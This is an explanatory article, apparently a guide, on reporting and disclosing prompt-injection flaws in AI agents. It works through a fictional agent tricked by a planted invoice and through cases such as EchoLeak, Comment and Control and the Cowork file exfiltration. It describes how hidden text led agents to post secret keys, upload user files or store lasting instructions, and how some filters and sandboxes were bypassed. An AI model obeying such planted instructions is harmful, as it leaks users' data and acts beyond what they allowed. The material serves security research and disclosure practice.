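Account bans can also prevent a researcher from finishing her tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. HackerOne's statement could provide some of this protection at companies that adopt it, but a researcher still needs to check whether the terms mention account access.

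### Testing and recording the result

The researcher should test Wren with two accounts of her own, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and use an invented bank statement. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid attacks on other people's accounts. If she comes across someone else's data, OpenAI's rules require her to stop, report it at once and delete any copies. She shouldn't put the planted text on a public page, where strangers' agents might read and follow it.

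She then has to record exactly what she tested. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing a common form for reporting AI flaws. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through its developer interface and inside other companies' products. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box.

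The researcher should also note which apps were connected, whether memory was on, and which actions needed approval. The report should include the date and time of the test, since the model may change while the version number stays the same.

A vendor can usually confirm a report of an ordinary flaw by reproducing it once. Attacks on agents depend partly on chance, so the vendor also needs to know how many times the attack was tried and how many times it worked. The vendor's analyst can then work out how many tries to make. If an attack works in 65 per cent of attempts, three independent tries have about a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If it works in 5 per cent, the analyst needs 59 tries for a 95 per cent chance.

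The count is useful only if the researcher includes her failures. She should decide on the planted text and the number of attempts before she starts, and open a new session each time so that earlier attempts don't influence later ones. If she stops as soon as the attack works, she will tend to overstate its success rate. She should also run the task without the planted text, to check whether Wren forwards statements for some other reason.

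Next, the researcher has to show who could be harmed, and how. A screenshot of an agent repeating a rude sentence from a web page shows that the agent can follow planted text, but a vendor could reasonably ask what damage this does. She can demonstrate the damage by getting the agent to send a dummy bank statement to the attacker's mailbox, and she doesn't need to take anything more.

Her proposed remedy should be something the vendor can build and test. "Train the model to resist injection" is sensible but vague, and a differently worded invoice might still get through. A rule outside the model that blocks email to unfamiliar addresses would also work against wording nobody has tried yet.

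### A short example

Her report to Wren's vendor could read as follows, with the planted text in an attachment that only the vendor's security staff should open.

> Title: Wren forwards a user's bank statement after reading an invoice
>
> Product and settings: Wren 4.2 for Windows, personal plan, used in Ireland on 9 November 2026 between 14:00 and 17:00 GMT. The app showed the model as "Wren Standard", with no version number. One mailbox was connected, memory was off, and approval for outgoing email was off, which is the default.
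>
> Steps: I used two mailboxes that I own. I sent an invoice containing the attached text from the first mailbox to the second, then asked Wren to list the unpaid invoices in the second.
>
> Result: In 13 of 20 attempts, each in a new session, Wren forwarded a dummy bank statement to the first mailbox and then listed the invoices without mentioning the email. In six attempts it read the invoice but forwarded nothing. In one it did not open the invoice. Without the planted text, it forwarded nothing in 20 attempts. With approval for outgoing email on, it sent nothing without my permission in 20 attempts.
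>
> Harm: Anyone who can email a Wren user may be able to obtain private messages from that user's mailbox. The user only has to ask for a routine list and would see nothing unusual in the reply.
>
> Suggested remedy: By default, require approval before Wren sends email to an address the user has not named.
>
> Disclosure: I have told nobody else. I would like to publish after you have released a fix, on a date we agree.

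The attack succeeded in 65 per cent of all attempts, and in 68 per cent of the 19 attempts in which Wren opened the invoice. The vendor can calculate both rates because the report includes the attempt in which Wren did not open it. The tests with approval turned on support the proposed remedy by showing that an existing setting can stop the email.

Thirteen successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 65 per cent, which is above OpenAI's threshold of 50 per cent, but 20 attempts are too few to show that the true rate is also above it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43 to 82 per cent. With 65 successes in 100 attempts, it would run from 55 to 74 per cent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a reporter must make. A short test could lead OpenAI to reject a qualifying attack, because an attack with a true rate of 60 per cent would succeed in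 fewer than half of ten attempts about 17 per cent of the time.

The threshold spares OpenAI's staff reports that would take many hours to confirm. But it measures danger poorly, because an attacker who plants text where thousands of agents will read it can do great harm even with a success rate of 10 per cent. When the rate is low, a vendor could ask for more attempts instead of excluding the attack.

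The last line of the example is also useful because organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they prioritise them partly by whether the flaw is already public. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only Google's and CERT/CC's included a question about this. After receiving the report, the vendor decides whether it describes a vulnerability and how serious it is. The vendor and the researcher then have to agree on when the researcher may publish.

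### When one flaw affects several vendors

Suppose Wren runs on another company's model and the same invoice also hijacks a competing agent. The researcher should normally start with Wren's vendor, which controls what Wren can do and can test the whole product. If the attack works on several products that share a model, she should also tell the model's developer. If a mail connector's code contributed to the leak, she should tell the company that supplies it.

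Vendors give different instructions on where to report a flaw. Microsoft sends people who find a flaw in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, while Anthropic asks for a separate report to each affected organisation. Microsoft (2025) has also promised to pay for critical flaws that directly affect its online services, even when the faulty code belongs to someone else. Some finders therefore don't have to work out who wrote the code, but its owner may not learn of the flaw.

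Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or name the AI services they use and tell researchers where to report. Otherwise, an outsider may not know which model is involved.

Anthropic tells researchers not to share a flaw with third parties until it gives written permission, but allows them to report similar flaws in other companies' products. The safest course is to test each product and write each report separately, without passing one vendor's details to another. If there are too many vendors for this, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact them.

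Researchers had already called for standard reports, legal protection and ways to relay flaws along the supply chain. Longpre and colleagues' open-source FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the reporting part. Their comparison of 12 systems found five recurring problems:

1. Researchers have trouble finding the right channel and learning how it works. Many of those consulted didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.
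2. Organisations differ on what they accept and how they classify it.
3. Forms ask for different information and often omit details that developers need. Their length ranges from 7 fields at OpenAI's security bounty to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.
4. Recipients seldom share reports with others who may have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass them to competitors.
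5. Few systems explain what to do when the evidence itself may be illegal to possess, as with child sexual abuse material.

The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter receives guidance on the proper authorities and can't submit the material through the form. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions relevant to the case. It has six required core fields and up to 30 fields in all.

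The reporter can download the finished report without storing it on FLARE-AI's server, or send it from the server. If she names a model, the software suggests its developer and other relevant recipients, such as security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. It then sends a standard report, readable by people and computers, to each recipient she chooses, through a direct connection or an official email address. In Wren's case, one submission could reach the agent's vendor, the model's developer and CERT/CC.

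Someone reporting a flaw would still need to check each recipient's rules. A bounty program may require its own form, and sending the report to a public incident database at the same time could break a vendor's confidentiality terms. Longpre and colleagues also warn that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers looking for unpatched weaknesses. Not storing the reports by default reduces that risk.

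FLARE-AI is available as a public demo, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tested whether early versions of the form were usable by filing real flaws they had already found, and the team used their comments to fix unclear terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues give no figures for regular use and leave the form's effect on the number of reports and the speed of handling them to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to faster fixes.

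## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability and who is told

A vendor that receives a report has to decide whether the attack works, whether it is a vulnerability, how serious it is, what to change and whom to tell. Vendors have answered these questions differently for similar attacks. In April 2026, a researcher published attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies had paid bounties, and Anthropic had rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, but none had issued a CVE or an advisory. In August, another researcher presented attacks on coding agents that used three flaws, two of which already had CVEs.

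### Reproducing the attack and dismissing false reports

An analyst at the vendor of Wren, the fictional browser agent, would first repeat the researcher's steps with the same settings. The attack worked in 13 of her 20 attempts, so a few tries should be enough to reproduce it. If they all fail, the analyst should check, before closing the report, whether the vendor has replaced the model since her test.

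The report may also describe a flaw that doesn't exist. A language model can write such a report in minutes, with plausible steps to reproduce the flaw and a confident claim of damage. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. He wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year looked like AI-generated junk, and that only about 5 per cent of all reports described real vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

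False reports take longer to dismiss when the alleged attack works only some of the time. One test is usually enough to check a claim that a certain file crashes a mail program. To reject a claim that an agent obeys planted text 5 per cent of the time, a tester needs 59 failed attempts for 95 per cent confidence, which takes almost five hours at five minutes each. If 95 out of 100 such reports are false, the vendor spends about 470 hours on the false ones. Scripts can run most of the attempts, but someone still has to set up the accounts and the planted material.

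Vendors have good reason to demand transcripts and success counts, and to close reports that lack them. They have less reason to reject a report just because a machine wrote it, since automated tools also find real flaws. With strict triage, though, an overworked analyst can close a valid report.

### Deciding whether the attack crossed a boundary

Wren's vendor might accept that the attack works and still say that the product behaved as designed. The user had connected her mailbox and had not turned on approval for outgoing email, so Wren had permission to send mail. The researcher would answer that the user had never allowed a stranger to decide what Wren sent for her.

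The researcher has the better argument under the CVE Program's rules. The rules define a vulnerability to include conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", so the vendor need not have promised anything in writing. Behaviour without a security impact shouldn't count, but the rules list an increase in an attacker's access as one such impact. The attack increased the stranger's access because he could previously only send the user email and now has her bank statement.

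### Scoring the severity

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's severity ratings to flaws that arise from using AI. In its current severity table, Microsoft rates prompt injection mainly by what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
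| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user | Nothing | Critical |
| The same | One or more clicks, or similar | Important |

Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. It lists harmful or misleading content separately and marks it as in or out of scope, without a severity rating. It does not treat extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability. It rates the extraction of another user's input as Important if the input is confidential and Low if it is general or public.

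The middle column is hard to apply to agents. Wren's user doesn't click on anything in the invoice, but the attack can't start until she asks for her unpaid bills. Analysts could disagree about whether that request counts as interaction. Not counting it makes more sense, because she would make the request anyway and it gives her no chance to notice the attack.

Whether the victim has to act also affects a flaw's CVSS score. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over a network, without an account or special conditions. The flaw exposes all the confidential data within reach and allows some changes, and the damage extends beyond the faulty component. Under CVSS version 3.1, this flaw scores 9.3 (critical) if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 8.2 (high) if she does.

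CVSS has no field for an attack success rate either. An analyst can mark an attack as complex if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which would lower the 9.3 to 7.5. But an attack that works 10 per cent of the time would then get the same score as one that works 60 per cent of the time. Vendors could show this difference by publishing the success rate next to the score.

### Choosing what to change

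Wren's vendor has four kinds of remedy. It can change the code so that Wren can't email an address the user has never written to, although this also blocks some legitimate first messages. It can train the model to resist planted text. It can require approval for outgoing email by default, much as the researcher suggested. Or it can advise users in the documentation to turn approval on themselves.

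Whether a vendor repairs a flaw or only documents it affects who needs to be told. Users may have nothing to do if the vendor repairs the flaw on its own servers, but they have to protect themselves if it changes only the documentation. The CVE rules advise numbering authorities, or CNAs, to disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the vendor have to act or assess their own risk. Flaws that are only documented should therefore be more likely to get a public notice, but in the coding-agent cases they were less likely to get one.

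### Hosted products and behaviour the vendor intended

Microsoft had already published a prompt injection flaw in a hosted product under an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, in June 2025. Researchers at Aim Security had found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail, leak a company's internal data. In this attack, which they called EchoLeak, the victim did not have to open the email or click a link, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to the message. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

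An identifier is still useful in such a case because it gives customers, researchers and insurers one name for the flaw, which a company can use when asking whether anyone took its data before the repair. Under the current CVE rules, a record can identify a product by dates as well as version numbers. If all the affected products exist only as hosted services, the record must carry a tag indicating this. A CVE Numbering Authority can't refuse an identifier solely because a product runs in the cloud.

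The rules leave more room for argument when a vendor says that a product worked as intended. The current version, in force since 25 August 2026, treats four situations differently:

- Insecure default settings should generally count as vulnerabilities, especially if they surprise users or let an attacker exploit the product directly. A CNA may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently well documented.
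- A well-documented change from the default that an authorised user makes should not count.
- A way round an inherently imperfect detector should not count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
- If the CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier.

Approval was off by default in Wren, which favours assigning a CVE. The decision would be harder if approval had been on by default and the user had turned it off after reading a clear warning.

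The CVE Program reworded its guidance on default settings and imperfect detectors in this version of its rules. The previous version, from May 2025, was in force when the attacks of April 2026 became public.

### "Comment and Control"

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents that work inside GitHub. The first was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests (proposed code changes) for security problems. The tool copied the title of a pull request straight into Claude's instructions, so whoever proposed the change could write a title that made Claude run commands and publish the project's secret keys in its review.

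Aonan Guan called the attack "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the term for the channel through which attackers direct hijacked machines. This attack used GitHub itself as the channel, both to deliver instructions and to send out the stolen keys. Many projects run such agents automatically whenever someone opens a pull request or reports an issue, so the attack may work without the victim doing anything.

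According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan reported the flaw through HackerOne in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could reach more sensitive data, such as access tokens, and he showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid him $100 and updated the tool's documentation. It also blocked a command that he had used. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 offer the same amount for a report that leads to a documented risk, so the company may have seen the flaw mainly as a documentation issue.

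Guan then tried the same approach elsewhere with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to issues on GitHub, posted its own access key in a public comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan puts it at $1,337. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he said Google had added protective instructions to the model's prompt. The agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who got past those instructions could do as much as before.

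The third agent was GitHub Copilot. A user has to assign an issue to it, but can't see instructions that an attacker has hidden in the issue's text. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had added three protections outside the model: a filter meant to keep secrets away from the agent's commands, a scanner that looks for secrets in its work, and a firewall. Guan got past all three. GitHub first closed his report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. He then examined the product's code and showed that the filter was designed to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

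The strongest ground for a CVE in the Copilot case is the filter, which covered only part of the agent's environment and left the same secrets accessible elsewhere. A programmer can identify and close a gap like that, even if planted text can still manipulate the model. Simply getting past a scanner that recognises secrets by their appearance wouldn't count under the current rules, because such a scanner is an imperfect detector.

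When Guan published on 15 April 2026, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or issued an advisory. None replied to Lyons's questions, so their reasoning is known mainly from the replies Guan quotes. Anthropic's reasoning was that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

### Whether Anthropic had already warned users

According to the headline of a VentureBeat article, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, one vendor's system card had predicted the leak. Anthropic gives the plainest warning in the README for its *Claude Code Security Review*, where it states that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on pull requests they trust. Anthropic also recommends a GitHub setting that requires approval before the tool runs on an outsider's work.

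Guan and Lyons both describe this documentation as part of Anthropic's response to Guan's report, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic had warned users before October 2025. A similar sentence in a system card would not have helped much, since few of the tool's users would have seen it.

### The Novee findings

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented another set of attacks in August 2026 at Black Hat, a US security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged hid instructions in GitHub issues to steal secrets from the vendors' own code repositories while their agents ran with default settings. He traced the attacks to decisions in the agents' code about what to trust.

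This time, two of the vendors' responses included a CVE identifier. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code and assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google gave the Gemini CLI flaw, CVE-2026-12537, the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed how the agent decides what to trust when it runs without a person present. OpenAI changed its documentation for Codex, and ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) notes that Codex users have to change their own workflows.

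### What separated the cases

| Case | What the attack needed | What the vendor changed | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email and an ordinary question from the user | The service, on Microsoft's servers | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Comment and Control: Claude Code Security Review | A project that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets | One blocked command, and the documentation | None at publication |
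| Comment and Control: Gemini CLI Action | An agent that answers outsiders' issues | Instructions to the model | None at publication |
| Comment and Control: GitHub Copilot | A user who assigns the attacker's issue to the agent | Further restrictions under study | None at publication |
| Novee: Claude Code | Default settings | Several patches | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Novee: Gemini CLI | Default settings | The way it decides what to trust | CVE-2026-12537 |
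| Novee: Codex | Default settings | Documentation | None reported |

Severity does not explain the difference, since EchoLeak received an identifier at 9.3 and the Claude tool received none at 9.4.

Default settings explain more of the vendors' responses. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets when a pull request comes from someone else's copy of the code. A stranger could steal keys through Claude Code Security Review only if the project had chosen less restrictive settings, which Guan says some projects do. Anthropic could reasonably hold those projects partly responsible. The explanation is weaker for the other two agents in his study. The attack on Gemini came through issues and comments, so the limit on pull requests didn't apply, and the attack on Copilot relied on a user assigning the agent work as usual. An attack also worked against Codex with its default settings, but OpenAI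 responded with documentation.

The type of remedy best matches which findings received an identifier. In all three cases with an identifier, the vendor changed the product's own behaviour. In most of the others, it changed documentation or the model's instructions, or was still considering what to do. The exception is Anthropic's review tool, where the company changed the code to block a command. If vendors do assign identifiers according to the remedy, they are misapplying the CVE rules, which tell CNAs to assign them to vulnerabilities, not to fixes.

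Seven cases are too few to settle the question. The vendors may also have become more willing to assign identifiers after the criticism in April, though none has said so.

### The argument for "working as intended"

A vendor may have sensible reasons for declining to issue a CVE for prompt injection. A CVE record usually lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. If every version of every agent can follow planted text, such a record would mark them all as vulnerable indefinitely. Scanners would flag every installation, and security teams could neither clear the warnings nor use the CVE to decide which machines to update first. It would be better to describe the weakness once, in the product's documentation, as a limit on what people should use the product for.

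Users also make choices that the vendor can't control. A code-review agent has to read other people's code. If a project's owner lets strangers start the agent, gives it powerful tools and stores valuable keys where it can reach them, a theft of those keys depends on all three decisions. Security teams wouldn't normally blame a database's maker if a customer published the administrator's password. Under the CVE rules, this argument now applies to well-documented changes from a safe default.

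The third reason is fatigue. Organisations receive more security notices than they can act on at once, and a notice without a remedy takes time away from flaws they can fix. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers became much less likely to reject a dangerous command after seeing dozens of requests. Security teams reading advisories are in a different situation, but they could plausibly learn to ignore warnings in a similar way.

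Critics accept part of this. *AI vendors response to security flaws*, an article from The Register, criticizes AI companies for calling flaws in their own products "expected behavior" and quietly adding a note to the documentation. But it also says that vendors couldn't fully fix prompt injection even if they wanted to. Guan himself writes that the injection in these attacks is not a bug, because the agents have to read text that can contain it to do their work. He wants vendors to limit the agents' tools and publish advisories, which they can do without fully fixing prompt injection.

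### Users on old versions

A fictional company installed Claude Code Security Review in September 2025 and pinned it to that month's version, a common precaution against malicious updates. Two months later, Anthropic blocked the command and rewrote the README. The company's copy didn't change, and its staff had no reason to reread instructions they had already followed. Its scanner didn't report the problem because there was no CVE to match.

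Guan told Lyons he knew some users were pinned to a vulnerable version. The example in Anthropic's README takes the newest code each time the tool runs, so people who copied it would have received the block automatically. An advisory mattered most to people who had taken the extra precaution of pinning a version, because they would not have received the block.

The arguments against notifying this company are weak. It could have updated the tool, required approval for outsiders' pull requests, or removed the keys, so a notice would have been useful even without a complete fix. It had also chosen its configuration before Anthropic wrote the warning, so it could hardly have accepted a risk that the documentation did not yet describe. Fatigue is a reason to send fewer notices about minor problems, but a poor one for withholding notice of a flaw that the vendor itself scored at 9.4.

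The case for giving Anthropic's flaw an identifier is strong because Anthropic had rated it critical, changed the code and asked users to change their settings. The case for GitHub's is less clear because users had no update to install. They could still have stopped assigning issues written by strangers to the agent, but GitHub would have had to tell them why.

The "by design" argument should still affect how a vendor words such an advisory. Guan points out that blocking one command leaves other routes to the same secrets, although he did not attempt a full bypass after Anthropic's change. Calling the flaw "fixed" would therefore mislead readers. The advisory could instead name the unsafe configuration, list the versions without the block, and explain that planted text may still hijack the agent in newer versions. The record would then describe one route to the secrets in one product, rather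 than prompt injection in general. The CVE rules also let a CNA assign a new identifier to any vulnerability that remains after an incomplete fix.

People could search for a CVE, and other tools and news services could pass it on, neither of which is true of an unannounced edit to a README. A CVE would still not reach everyone, because some scanners recognise software by version number and would miss a copy identified only by a commit hash.

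### Tracking a flaw without a CVE

A security team first needs to know which agents the company runs. For each one, it should list the exact version, the model if known, what the agent reads, which tools it can use, which secrets it can access, and who can start it. Without this list, the team can't tell whether a researcher's post applies to the company.

Next, the team should follow the places where vendors and researchers describe flaws without an identifier, such as README files, release notes, help pages and researchers' own sites. A simple program can report when a README changes, and would have caught Anthropic's edit in November 2025, five months before Guan's post. Someone then has to read the change and decide whether it matters.

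The team can give the flaw an internal number and handle it like any other. A record at the fictional company could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Internal number | AGENT-2026-014 |
| Product | Claude Code Security Review, September 2025 version, in 14 repositories |
| Source | Guan's post of 15 April 2026; Anthropic's README |
| Exposure | Outsiders can start the tool with access to secrets in 2 repositories |
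| Severity | Vendor's score 9.4; critical for those 2 repositories, low for the other 12 |
| Immediate action | Switch the tool off in the 2 repositories; search its logs for secrets; replace any keys it could reach |
| Lasting action | Update; require approval for outside contributors; allow only the tools a review needs |
| Owner and deadline | Head of developer tools, 17 April |
| Look again when | The README changes, the vendor releases a new version, or someone assigns a CVE |

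The vendor's score is only a starting point, because the same flaw can be critical in a public project and almost harmless in one that accepts no outside contributions. The team should search the logs even if the pull requests look normal, because, as Lyons notes, an attacker can restore an innocent title and delete the agent's comment after the attack.

The team can also try to get a CVE identifier. MITRE, the American nonprofit that acts as a CNA of last resort, accepts requests from a flaw's discoverer if the supplier refuses to submit one or can't be reached. The discoverer's claim must be unique and valid under the rules. A company that only uses the product would therefore do best to ask the researcher to apply, and could offer evidence that its installation was exposed. If a CVE is assigned, the team should add it to the internal record and keep the old number, since the company's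 notes and tickets will refer to it.

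## Choosing when to publish and how much to reveal

When a vendor issues no advisory, users depend on the researcher who found the flaw to make it public, and the researcher has to decide when to publish and how much detail to give. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor published an attack on Anthropic's Cowork two days after the product's launch. At the time, another firm, Zenity, was withholding an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, which it kept private for 132 days in all. Both decisions were defensible, because Perplexity was working on a repair, while Anthropic had launched Cowork with a weakness it had known about since October.

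### The researcher's options

| Option | Whom it protects | Whom it exposes | Facts that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a fix | Users who can't protect themselves | Users who could have taken precautions if they had known | The vendor is making progress and can close the route |
| Publish after a fixed period | Users of products whose vendors would otherwise delay | Everyone still using the product if the vendor misses the deadline | The vendor can fix the flaw but may not hurry |
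| Publish at once | Users who see the report and can act on it | Users who don't see it, especially if it includes a working attack | The flaw is already public, attackers are using it, or the vendor has declined to fix it |
| Publish the weakness without a working attack | Users who can change a setting or stop using the feature | Users who don't hear of it, if a skilled attacker rebuilds the attack | Users need to know now, and the attack is hard to rebuild |

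The last option is to withhold some details, which a researcher can do whatever the publication date. Suppose Wren's vendor refuses to change its default settings, but users can still protect themselves by turning on approval for outgoing email. She could publish that advice and her attack's success rate but leave out the text she planted in the invoice, so that an attacker would have to write and test his own version.

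Leaving out the planted text slows a skilled attacker less than an unskilled one. Zenity's researchers refined their text on two accounts of their own until it worked across many ordinary requests, and an attacker could do the same before approaching a victim. The omission therefore gives users some time and stops the least skilled attackers, but it doesn't make publication safe.

If no setting had protected Wren's users, they could have done little with an early report except stop using the product. The researcher would have had more reason to wait, provided the vendor was making progress. That reason would be weaker if attackers were known to be exploiting the flaw, because secrecy would mainly keep the victims uninformed. Project Zero gives vendors only seven days to fix a flaw in such cases.

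### How the Cowork attack became public

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the earlier flaw, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in Claude's code interpreter. The interpreter runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default could reach only a short list of websites, under a setting called "Package managers only". The list also included Anthropic's programming interface, where anyone can open an account. Rehberger showed that planted text could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account, up to 30 megabytes at a time.

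Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. An hour later, the report was closed as out of scope on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. He disagreed, because a default network setting had allowed the data to leave. On 30 October, Anthropic accepted that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake.

Rehberger had published his account by then. He withheld the exact planted text, which made the attack somewhat harder to copy, since Claude had refused it for a long time before he found a version that worked. But he explained how the upload worked and suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That rule would stop the upload regardless of the planted text.

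Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, Anthropic said it built the product in a week and a half. Cowork had the same weakness, and attackers could steal more because users could connect it to folders on their own computers.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days later. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of property documents, uploaded a Word file presented as a new skill for Claude, and asked Cowork to use it. Hidden text in the file made Cowork send a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route.

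PromptArmor said it went public because Anthropic had "acknowledged this risk and put it on users". It said Anthropic told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions, but also encouraged them to let Cowork organise their desktops. PromptArmor hoped a demonstration would help people recognise suspicious actions.

Publishing at once was reasonable, though there were better reasons for it than those given. Rehberger's account had been public for at least 76 days, so attackers could already read about the method. Cowork's new users, many of them not programmers, were much less likely to have seen it, and they could protect themselves by not connecting confidential folders. The hope that they would learn to spot the attack is less convincing, because to see the upload they had to expand a line showing that Claude was running a command, and then understand the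 command.

PromptArmor's article doesn't mention contacting Anthropic first. A few days' notice might have produced a fix before publication, but Anthropic had already had 81 days since Rehberger's report. Anthropic responded more quickly after publication. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine in which Cowork runs, restricting access to sensitive files and changing how the machine interacted with the vulnerable interface.

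On the same day, Anthropic extended Cowork from subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month to those paying $20 (Willison, 2026). Neither Apostol nor PromptArmor gives a date for Anthropic closing the route, and PromptArmor's article still describes the underlying flaws as unresolved. A Cowork user can't tell from either account whether the attack would work today.

The warning reached some users quickly. The morning after PromptArmor published its article, a member of a group at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US research centre, replied to an email headed *Introducing Cowork, a powerful new tool for your desktop* (2026). They linked to the article and advised colleagues against using Cowork outside careful experiments, though they added that the attack needed "some contrivance". Readers could weigh the danger because PromptArmor had listed what the victim had to do for the attack to work.

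### Three reports that gave the vendor more time

The table gives the dates for the Cowork attack, the flaw behind it and three other cases. Zenity's PleaseFix is a group of attacks on browser agents, including the attack on Comet through a calendar invitation. ZombieAgent is the security company Radware's attack on ChatGPT. Rein Security attacked a retailer's shopping assistant.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | Time from report to publication | Vendor named |
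|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger: Claude's code interpreter | 25 October 2025 | No date given | By 30 October 2025 | At most 5 days | Yes, Anthropic |
| PromptArmor: Cowork | 25 October 2025, by Rehberger | No date given | 14 January 2026 | 81 days | Yes, Anthropic |
| Zenity: PleaseFix in Comet | 22 October 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 3 March 2026 | 132 days | Yes, Perplexity |
| Radware: ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 104 days | Yes, OpenAI |
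| Rein: shopping assistant | 13 March 2026 | Not fixed at publication | 16 July 2026 | 125 days | No |

Perplexity took 43 days to acknowledge Zenity's report. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* records that the first fix arrived on 23 January, three days after the original 90-day period ended. Zenity tested it and found a way round it on 27 January. Perplexity began work on a second fix that day, and Zenity extended the period to 120 days. Publishing on day 90 would have exposed Comet's users to an attack that still worked. Zenity confirmed the second fix on 13 February and published 18 days later (Zenity, 2026).

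Zenity published the full text of its planted invitation and explained how it had got past Comet's safeguards. By then, Comet's users were safe from that particular attack. But Zenity says PleaseFix affects browsers from several vendors, and its technical post reports a fix only for Comet. Leaving out the invitation's wording would have been safer for users of the other browsers, and Zenity could still have told those vendors what to test.

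Radware reported an attack called ShadowLeak to OpenAI in June 2025 and learned of the fix on 3 September. It reported a later attack, ZombieAgent, on 26 September. By then, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, because an attacker could use an altered address to send out stolen data. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way round that restriction, along with attacks that spread to the victim's contacts or store lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

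Radware published 23 days after OpenAI's fix, but TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* noted that there were no details of how the fix worked. Those details matter most for the attack on memory, because a fix could stop ChatGPT from storing new instructions without removing those an attacker had already planted. Users had no way to tell whether OpenAI had removed them, so anyone who had shared an unfamiliar file with ChatGPT would have been wise to check its saved memories. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published on 28 January, explained the company's general protections against data theft through web addresses.

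Rein is the only one of the three that published before a fix. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein found the flaws on 12 March, reported them the next day and allowed 90 days before disclosure. It published 35 days after that period ended, without naming the retailer, "for legal reasons" that it did not explain. Rein says it ran code inside the assistant's backend, so it may have feared a claim over unauthorised access.

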